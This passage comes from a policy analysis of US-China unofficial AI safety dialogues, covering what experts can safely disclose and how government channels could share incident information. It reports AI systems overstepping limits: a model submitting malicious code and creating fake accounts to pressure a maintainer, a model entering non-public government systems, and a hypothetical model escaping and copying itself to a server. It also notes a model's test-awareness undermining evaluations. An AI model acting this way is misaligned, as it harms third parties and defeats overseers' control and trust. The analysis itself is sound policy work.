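Siddiqui and colleagues note that common ground does not show where a dialogue would be most valuable. It also does not show where one would be safe. The overlap ratings in the table below are theirs, and the estimates of disclosure risk are inferences from the arguments above about proliferation and capabilities.

| Subject | Overlap in the 2024 documents | Likely disclosure risk |
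|---|---|---|
| Reliability of commercial products | Strong | Low |
| Using AI to find security flaws in software | Strong, as part of using AI for safety | High if participants describe what their own models can find |
| Labelling AI-generated content | Moderate | Low |
| Tests for weapons-related abilities | Moderate | High |
| How developers should assess risks | Weak | Low if participants use published methods |

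Software flaws are the clearest example of a high-risk subject on which the United States and China have common ground. Biden's order asked the Pentagon to try using AI to find and fix them, and the Chinese company Tencent has written about using AI to predict cyber threats. Both countries want better defences, but a person who explains how well her company's model finds flaws also reveals how well it could help an attacker.

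Guest and Williams considered risk assessments and some other company practices fairly safe to discuss, but Siddiqui and colleagues found little agreement on risk assessments. This disagreement could be a good reason to discuss them, because experts who already agree have less to learn from each other.

The three studies differ most on evaluations. Guest and Williams would let participants share technical insights about evasion tests, including some unpublished ones that a rule limiting them to public information would not allow. Bucknall and colleagues would begin with less sensitive tests, such as those for bias. Siddiqui and colleagues recommended that governments discuss evaluations related to national security, and that track-two groups discuss newer ideas, such as registering powerful models with the government.

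Disclosing test results seems best left to officials, who can get permission to reveal them. Track-two experts can still discuss who should run the tests and what should happen when a model fails one.

The studies also differ on verification, which Bucknall and colleagues consider one of the safest areas but Guest and Williams do not include among their seven themes. *The Closing Window* (2026) goes much further and recommends that the United States and China tell each other where their major AI data centres are and how capable their internal systems have become. This would help each country judge whether the other was close to building something catastrophically dangerous. Guest and Williams steer participants away from the same information because they were worried about leaks, whereas this proposal is for exchanges that governments choose to make. Unofficial experts could discuss which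 facts would be worth exchanging without revealing any of them.

A subject's name can also hide a disagreement. Transparency towards users is one of the areas of strongest overlap, yet *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) lists "algorithmic transparency" among the issues that have become highly politicised. Both descriptions may be accurate, because Chinese rules require companies to tell users how they recommend content, but the Chinese government may not want those companies to explain their algorithms to the US government.

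Agreement among the three studies is weaker evidence than it looks because they were not fully independent. Saad Siddiqui co-wrote both 2025 papers and advised Guest and Williams on theirs, and Oliver Guest commented on a draft of one of the 2025 papers. The researchers all belong to a small field whose members read each other's work.

### What has changed since 2024

Some of the 2024 advice is out of date, because developers now publish more and their models can do more.

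Company safety plans have become easier to discuss because American and Chinese participants can now compare published documents and ask why they differ. The main examples in 2024 came from Anthropic and OpenAI. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published their own framework for managing the risks of advanced AI, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites. Seventeen Chinese companies had also signed a set of safety commitments by then.

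Participants who discuss biological weapons or cyberattacks also reveal less than they would have in 2024. Casper and colleagues report that several developers have since announced that their tests cannot rule out a high risk of their models helping with biological or cyber attacks. A participant who repeats this reveals nothing new, but would do so by saying that a developer's next model is more dangerous.

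Experts can now discuss the weaknesses of safety tests using public examples. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, found that Anthropic's Claude 4.6 produced so many remarks about being tested that the results were not reliable evidence of how well its goals matched its developers' intentions. Both sides have an interest in solving this problem and can begin without anyone's secret results.

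Chinese and American participants also have more shared evidence. China nominated a member of the panel that advised on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of research on AI risks. The United States is not listed among the nominating countries, but American participants can still use the report. Models that anyone can download are now only three to 12 months behind the best private ones, according to Casper and colleagues, so researchers from both countries can examine the same fairly recent model and compare what they find.

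Staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei contributed to the Singapore report. Their companion report on AI agents sets out ten principles, including that people should be able to interrupt an agent and trace its actions. This shows that competitors can agree on a detailed public text about agents, but it does not show how much they told each other while writing it.

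The cyber abilities of AI models have become a much more sensitive subject. Casper and colleagues report that new models raised the number of real flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000 per cent. Describing a cyber test might now reveal a flaw that nobody has fixed, as well as roughly how good the model is, which is all it might have revealed in 2024. General advice on how to repair software faster is still fairly safe to share.

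Biological tests are riskier to discuss for a similar reason. Models have outscored experts with doctorates on a test about laboratory work with viruses. A method for extracting dangerous knowledge from a model is therefore more useful now than when models knew little. It could also work on models that people have already downloaded, which developers cannot recall.

Work on multi-agent safety no longer appears to have few side effects. Businesses hesitate to use AI agents because they don't trust the technology, so Casper and colleagues describe progress on making agents reliable and secure as "as much an enabler of innovation as a safeguard". A method that stops a hundred agents from interfering with each other might prevent an accident, but it would also help a company sell those agents. Rules about who is responsible when agents from different companies interfere with each other are safer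 to discuss than methods for coordinating them.

Using AI to supervise AI has also become riskier to discuss. Siddiqui and colleagues suggested that scientists discuss how AI could help test new models, because both countries liked the idea. Frontier developers now rely on AI for much of this work internally. An engineer who explains which checks her company now leaves to AI may reveal how capable its unreleased models are.

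Casper and colleagues are more optimistic about sharing than the earlier studies. They describe risk thresholds and better tests for dangerous capabilities as areas of shared interest, and cite Bucknall and colleagues in support of cooperating on risk evaluations. However, Bucknall and colleagues considered evaluations harder to cooperate on than protocols or verification. Thresholds are the better candidate for a dialogue because experts can discuss how much help with a cyberattack would be too much without saying whether any model can provide it.

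Definitions of AI incidents have become more useful but not much more sensitive. According to EconoTimes, Bessent wants prompt warnings of "serious" incidents, and someone will have to define "serious". Unofficial experts could work on a definition using published and invented accidents, and some of the discussion may not need to be private. Brookings invited the public to watch an online discussion of the incident channel on 23 November, *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026).

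## What the restrictions cost and how more could be shared

Participants who keep to safe subjects and published facts have to leave out some of the best evidence about the risks of AI. Nobody has measured the effect of this, for example by comparing a dialogue that follows a public-information rule with a similar one that does not. Participants and researchers have reported some of the drawbacks below, while others are inferences from how the rules work. Most of them can arise even if the organiser has set no rule, because employers and secrecy laws also restrict what participants can say.

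### Evidence from unreleased models

Guest and Williams recommend using public information for most subjects but concede that this has drawbacks. They think discussions about which risks need international action might be more productive if experts could cite experiments with unreleased systems. They say the same about discussions of how AI might cause a catastrophe, where participants could describe new problems they had seen in their own companies' models. This is an opinion rather than a finding, but it is hard to disagree with. A group choosing "red lines" for AI development wants to know which dangerous abilities will appear next, and the people who have tested unreleased models know most about that.

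Officials who judge AI by the products on sale may also underestimate it. Guest and Williams mention that ChatGPT seems to have surprised many governments, and that some people call the Go-playing program AlphaGo a "Sputnik moment" for China. A dialogue could warn officials of the next surprise, but not if all its participants have to wait until a system is released to learn about it.

The gap between released and unreleased models matters more in 2026 than when Guest and Williams were writing. Anthropic's chief executive writes that AI is overtaking people "in domain after domain" (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). A Dutch blogger thought an earlier essay by Amodei showed how far publicly available models lag behind those in the laboratories (Vonk, 2026, *Anthropic wants to slow AI down*). On 30 November, Anthropic said it had paused the general release of new advanced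 models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). OpenAI and Anthropic had already begun to offer some models only to selected partners at first and to slow the release of others (Axios, 2026, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*).

If a company pauses releases but keeps improving its models in private, the gap between its private and released models widens. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Anthropic has also delayed some training. That delay should narrow the gap. Outsiders can't tell how large the gap is because they don't know what the companies are holding back.

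Under a public-information rule, participants can discuss what a company knows about a model once the company publishes it, whether or not it has released the model. For example, a company can publish test results for an unreleased model, and participants can then discuss them freely. If it withholds both the model and the results, its staff can't contribute anything on the subject they know best.

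Events in August 2026 show how far the public record can lag behind events inside a company. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic said on 14 August it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. About two and a half weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). The dates suggest the pause was already under way in mid-August. An American professor at a dialogue that week could have told Chinese colleagues about the report but not the pause, and an Anthropic employee who knew about the pause would have had to let them leave with the wrong impression.

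### How much is already public

The opposing argument is that developers now publish so much that experts could fill a three-day meeting with public material alone. Anthropic's August report is one example. In June the company also published *When AI builds itself*, about its progress towards AI that can improve itself. CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes it as a significant report on the pace of the AI race. The public sometimes learns about a danger before the model is released. According to Axios, OpenAI introduced new safety practices in August after finding that Astra, which it had not yet released, posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks.

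Participants can also examine open models, which are only months behind the best private ones, and compare the safety frameworks that laws now require large developers to publish. California's SB 53 has required this since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will require it from January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

Some published studies of incidents are detailed enough for experts to argue about. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) examines a test that the institute ran in July with internet access on and safeguards against cyberattacks off. During the test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute then replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person who had nothing to do with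 the test. The model attacked just as often, although when the institute asked it separately, its answers often described attacking as harmful. Chinese and American scientists could usefully discuss why a model does what it describes as harmful without revealing anything confidential.

This argument is right about many subjects. Experts who want to compare regulators, design an international institution or criticise a published test have more public material than they can use. The argument is weaker where companies choose what to publish. Anthropic's August report, for example, supported the company's case that it did not need to pause. The California and New York laws require incident reports to go to state authorities, so participants could discuss one only if somebody published it. Public information is therefore least adequate on what the next models will be able to do and what has recently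 gone wrong, both of which matter a lot to a dialogue on AI risks.

### Incidents that nobody has published

If participants may discuss only published incidents, they cannot compare unpublished ones. This drawback is an inference, and it would be very hard to document because nobody outside the companies can count incidents that the companies have not reported.

Comparing incidents is useful because a strange event can look like a fluke to the people who saw it. EconoTimes reports that during an internal exercise in June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. If a laboratory in Beijing had seen one of its models do something similar that month, each developer might have blamed a badly designed test. Comparing the two cases would have given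 their engineers a reason to look for a common cause.

The incidents described here all involved American models. If Chinese developers have had similar incidents and kept them private, Chinese experts can question Americans about real failures, while the Americans can only ask about hypothetical ones.

Access to unpublished incidents would also help experts decide which incidents governments should report to each other. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that the United States and China have no shared criteria for this, so one of them could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Experts can draft criteria from published and invented cases, but without the unpublished ones they cannot tell how many alerts those criteria would produce. Criteria that produced four alerts a year might work well, but officials would learn to ignore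 the alerts if there were 400 a year.

### Missing experts and general talk

According to the magazine article *MAD problem*, participants say that the technical experts who could make real progress on aligning standards are often absent. A commentator on China-US Focus made much the same complaint.

The reasons for their absence are less clear. Guest and Williams thought developers might be wary of sending employees who could reveal what the company had achieved internally. But engineers are also busy, and a company may see little benefit in a meeting that cannot decide anything. Political suspicion could also discourage attendance. CFR mentions reports that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers with the US National Security Agency to carry out offensive cyber operations, presumably against China and Iran. A Chinese scientist might hesitate to have dinner with that company's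 staff, whatever the organiser's rules.

The official talks in Geneva in May 2024 had a similar problem. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. Beijing could have sent engineers and authorised them to speak, but it evidently wanted something else from the meeting. Looser disclosure rules would not have changed that.

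Company experts who do attend may speak in generalities, though this is also an inference, since organisers do not publish transcripts. An engineer who says only "we test for that before release" follows her employer's rules but tells the group almost nothing. Her listeners cannot tell whether she is withholding the details or doesn't know them.

A discussion without details tends to turn to principles, on which almost everyone can agree. The Chinese side in the Thailand series preferred to start with principles, and the white paper that probably came out of it was fairly general. But restrictions on information are only one possible cause of this generality. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, written by a participant in track-two exchanges, notes that the two sides understand "AI safety" very differently. People who understand the term so differently have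 to spend time discussing definitions even if they are free to disclose everything.

Scientists have also reached specific proposals despite strict government secrecy. Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy* describes how participants in the Pugwash conferences looked for a way to tell earthquakes from secret nuclear tests. The Soviet participants disliked an American proposal for inspectors, so the group suggested "black box" seismic detectors instead. President Kennedy's science adviser and the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission both credited Pugwash with a breakthrough. The governments did not use the detectors, but the idea helped move the deadlocked talks that led to the Limited Test Ban Treaty.

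Researchers in many countries studied earthquakes and published what they found, so the Pugwash scientists could design a detector without knowing how either side built its bombs. AI experts often lack this advantage because much of the knowledge about how to test the most capable AI models belongs to the companies that build them.

### Claims that nobody can check

People at a dialogue sometimes make important claims that their listeners cannot check. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors and has helped fund the Brookings and Thailand dialogues, gives an example from unofficial nuclear talks. Chinese delegates assured the Americans that China would not make nuclear threats over Taiwan. The delegates may have been sincere and well informed, but they could not prove it, and their government could change its mind.

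A public-information rule reduces part of this problem. It keeps out boasts about secret projects and lets listeners look up any fact a speaker cites. But it also stops a speaker from supporting a true reassurance with private evidence. Suppose an engineer knows from unpublished tests that her company's new model cannot run a cyberattack without human help. Under the rule, she should not say so, and the Chinese participants may go on believing that the model is more dangerous than it is.

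Confidentiality rules make claims even harder to check for people who did not attend. Founders Pledge recommends that participants ask each other "how do I know what you say is true?", that briefings for officials flag claims that lack supporting evidence, and that organisers compare what they hear in different dialogues. It also says coordination between dialogues is ad hoc and very limited, so few organisers are likely to make such comparisons.

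Outside evaluators might be able to vouch for some claims. Amodei wants companies to accept "embedded evaluators", who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic has begun to do this. An evaluator who had seen the engineer's tests could confirm her statement without describing the tests. The company would still have to approve the disclosure, since the confirmation would itself be new information. Chinese participants would also have to trust the evaluator, which may be difficult if the evaluator is American and works at the company's invitation.

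### What Kimmel's survey can show

If restrictions on information made track-two discussions less realistic, participants might become too hopeful about what governments can agree on. Kimmel's 2026 survey found a difference of this kind but cannot show what caused it.

The seven former US officials in the survey had taken part in official talks with China under Presidents Obama, Trump and Biden. They and the six people from track-two or AI safety work scored each of the twelve subjects from 1 to 5 for feasibility and for value. Feasibility was the chance that government talks could make meaningful progress, and value was how much the subject mattered for reducing serious risks from advanced AI. Kimmel took some subjects from the paper by Siddiqui and colleagues and others from news coverage of the official dialogue.

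The former officials saw a better than even chance of progress on only two subjects, while the track-two group was more optimistic about nearly all of them and also considered them more urgent. When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, four subjects came out ahead:

- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats that current or near-future models could enable
- biosecurity controls on models
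- risks from non-state actors
- renewed talks on nuclear risk

Kimmel does not report asking the track-two group which rules they had followed, or whether they had followed any, so his findings do not establish whether they were optimistic because they had discussed only safe, public facts. The groups also differed in experience, as the former officials had spent years watching talks fail for reasons that had little to do with secrecy. Kimmel recalls that China suspended talks on military matters, law enforcement and climate change after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022. During the crisis over a Chinese spy balloon in 2023, the US defence secretary tried to use an emergency telephone line, and the Chinese military did not connect the call. People who remember these events may expect less from an AI hotline, however much they know about AI.

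The track-two group had chosen to work on AI safety or on unofficial talks. People who thought such work was hopeless would probably have chosen something else, and those who do it have a reason to believe in it. The former officials may also have seen classified assessments of China that made them more pessimistic. That would be an effect of government secrecy during their careers, not of an organiser's rule at a meeting.

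The sample is also too small to separate these explanations. If one of the six track-two respondents had given a subject a 5 instead of a 2, the group's average for that subject would have risen by half a point. People outside Kimmel's contacts might have answered differently. To isolate the effect of the rules, a researcher would need to survey similar people before and after dialogues with different rules.

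The survey is more useful for showing which subjects people want governments to discuss. Several of the top subjects concern weapons, whose details are best left to officials.

### Soviet beliefs about American biological weapons

Founders Pledge uses a Cold War example to argue that too little exchange between experts can be dangerous. President Nixon renounced biological weapons, and the United States signed the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, which bans them. According to Soviet defectors, decision-makers in Moscow suspected a trick to disarm the Soviet Union while the Americans continued their own programme in secret. The Soviet Union then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history.

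One of the defectors, Ken Alibek, wrote that the Soviets took defensive research at Fort Detrick, a US Army site in Maryland, as a sign of a larger offensive programme. Soviet intelligence had no concrete evidence of offensive work, but in Alibek's words, "there could be no doubt that such work continued". Founders Pledge suggests that more exchange between experts, including information showing the Americans' defensive intent, could perhaps have prevented the tragedy.

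That is true only if the Soviet leaders sincerely believed in an American programme and built theirs mainly because of it. The evidence for this is defectors' testimony. But officials who ran a huge secret programme had a good reason to tell themselves and their superiors that the enemy had one too. If they wanted the weapons anyway, correcting their beliefs about Fort Detrick would not have stopped them.

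Even if the belief was sincere, Alibek's account gives a reason to doubt that experts could have changed it. Soviet officials had already found no evidence of offensive work and concluded that the Americans were hiding it well. They could have similarly dismissed a reassuring American scientist as a liar or as someone deceived by his own government.

Better evidence, such as laboratory visits or records, might have helped. But defensive and offensive biology can look alike, because a scientist may need to grow a dangerous germ to test a vaccine against it. To prove that the work was defensive, the Americans might have had to reveal details that were secret or could have helped the Soviet programme, and only the US government could have allowed that.

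Other Cold War evidence better supports Founders Pledge's argument. The organisation cites the political scientist Matthew Evangelista, who found that the Soviet Union guarded even basic figures about its own and American forces so closely that Soviet moderates had to get them from foreign contacts. These contacts later helped the moderates win policy debates under Mikhail Gorbachev. In that case the information went to people who wanted to use it, and eventually to a leader willing to listen.

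The biological weapons case is therefore a better argument for disclosures that governments authorise than for letting private experts say more. A similar misunderstanding could arise over AI. A laboratory that tests how well its model can attack computer networks may want to prevent such attacks, but a rival could easily see the tests as weapons research. An engineer's assurance at a dialogue would do little to change that view.

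### Bringing officials into the room

Organisers could try to reduce these drawbacks by involving governments more closely. Suppose an unreleased American model escapes from a test and copies itself to a rented server before staff shut it down. The company has told the US government but not the public. The kind of meeting would determine what Chinese participants could learn about the escape. The answers in the table are inferences, because nobody has published a comparison.

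| Kind of meeting | What Chinese participants could learn about the escape | What the meeting could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Track two, public information only | Nothing about this case, but they could discuss how to handle one like it | – |
| Track two with official observers | Nothing more, unless the company and the government had cleared it in advance | Candour, especially in formal sessions |
| Track 1.5 | Perhaps that US officials are worried about escapes and what they would want from China after one | Some deniability, and the freedom to criticise officials |
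| Authorised government channel | What happened and whether the danger is over, as far as Washington permits | Deniability about the facts, and most of the informality |

Admitting official observers would change current practice least. Founders Pledge notes that they already attend some track-two meetings, and Tsinghua CISS has recommended including them in future China–Europe meetings. An observer hears the whole argument instead of one participant's memory of it, and can tell colleagues which objections seemed serious. But even with an observer present, no one could disclose secret information unless the observer's government and any company involved had cleared it before the meeting.

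Participants could speak less freely if government observers attended. According to Founders Pledge, Chinese participants often read prepared statements that follow the Communist Party's line in formal sessions, and may be more candid in side conversations. One explanation it gives is that others can easily monitor a formal session, while participants can choose which parts of a private conversation to report. An observer from their own government would take away some of that choice. An organiser could reduce this problem by inviting observers only to a final session where the group presents its ideas, but the observers would then miss the disagreements.

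Serving officials at a track 1.5 meeting can explain how their government sees a problem and respond to proposed solutions. An American official could describe what kind of warning the US government would find useful after an escape, without saying that one had happened. Officials speaking in a personal capacity are still bound by secrecy laws, so they could not describe an actual escape without permission.

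Governments have used unofficial meetings to send sensitive messages. In 2020, parts of the Chinese military apparently feared an imminent American attack in the South China Sea. A former US policymaker told Founders Pledge that Chinese officials signalled this fear through track-two and track 1.5 talks with American institutions. The message reached the Pentagon, whose leaders called their Chinese counterparts to say that the United States was not going to attack. The account of how the message travelled rests on one interview, but it suggests a sensible division of labour, in which the unofficial talks revealed China's fear and an official with the authority to speak for the United States gave the reassurance.

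Governments find it harder to disown what is said in a dialogue when serving officials take part. Founders Pledge describes "trial balloons", where officials ask track-two participants to suggest an idea and see how the other side reacts. If a retired general suggests it, the government can say that he was speaking for himself, but the other side will probably treat the same suggestion from a serving official as a signal, even if she was speaking for herself. Private experts may also hesitate to criticise a policy in front of the official who wrote it, particularly if they hope to work for the government again.

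Track 1.5 talks are also more exposed to political crises. A government that suspends official contacts can tell its officials not to attend, while private experts may be able to keep meeting. An organiser who wants officials to take part should therefore make sure the dialogue can continue without them.

### Channels that governments authorise

A government channel could carry the facts unofficial experts have to leave out, such as details of an unpublished incident or a test result from an unreleased model. The incident channel the two countries announced in September could be a start. Kimmel also recommends direct conversations about incidents the governments have observed and what they learned from them.

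The governments could share some information and withhold the rest. Kyle Chan, a China expert at Brookings, has proposed "sharing limited information about AI misuse or safety incidents". Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* quotes this proposal and argues that government technical experts should hold the conversation. After the imagined escape, Washington could tell Beijing that a model had escaped, that the escape was not an attack and that the danger was over. It could leave out how the model escaped, because that might help a rival build a better model.

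A government can disclose an incident only if it knows about it, so companies would have to report incidents to it promptly. Officials would then have to understand the reports and have the authority to pass them on. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither government yet has institutions that can evaluate models and also have authority over national security. Without them, there may be no one who both understands a test and has permission to discuss it.

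A channel also helps only if the other side answers, and the unanswered call during the balloon crisis shows that a government may ignore one when it is most needed.

Governments give up the most deniability when they disclose information officially. Once Washington has reported an escape, it cannot later call it a rumour, and Beijing could use the report to argue that American companies are reckless. Officials may therefore wait for lawyers to approve each sentence, and that delay would be serious in an emergency. They may also try to trade information for concessions. Global Times reported that the first AI session in September took place within the regular trade consultations. An official there might be tempted to withhold a safety warning until the other side gave way on tariffs or chips.

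Governments could also use the official channel to give unofficial experts better information. After an incident, they could agree on a short written account, remove the model's name and its method of escape, and send it to a track-two group. The American and Chinese experts would have the same facts and could disagree about them freely, and nobody would have to decide during a conversation what was safe to reveal. The governments could no longer deny the incident, but they could still disown the experts' conclusions.

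No AI dialogue has publicly described such an arrangement, though it would fit Kimmel's advice that governments ask outside experts for help and explain what they need to know. It might also suit Amodei, who wants the United States to coordinate with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls. The main weakness is that governments and companies would choose which incidents to share, and would probably prefer those their own staff had handled well. The experts could therefore learn very little about cover-ups.
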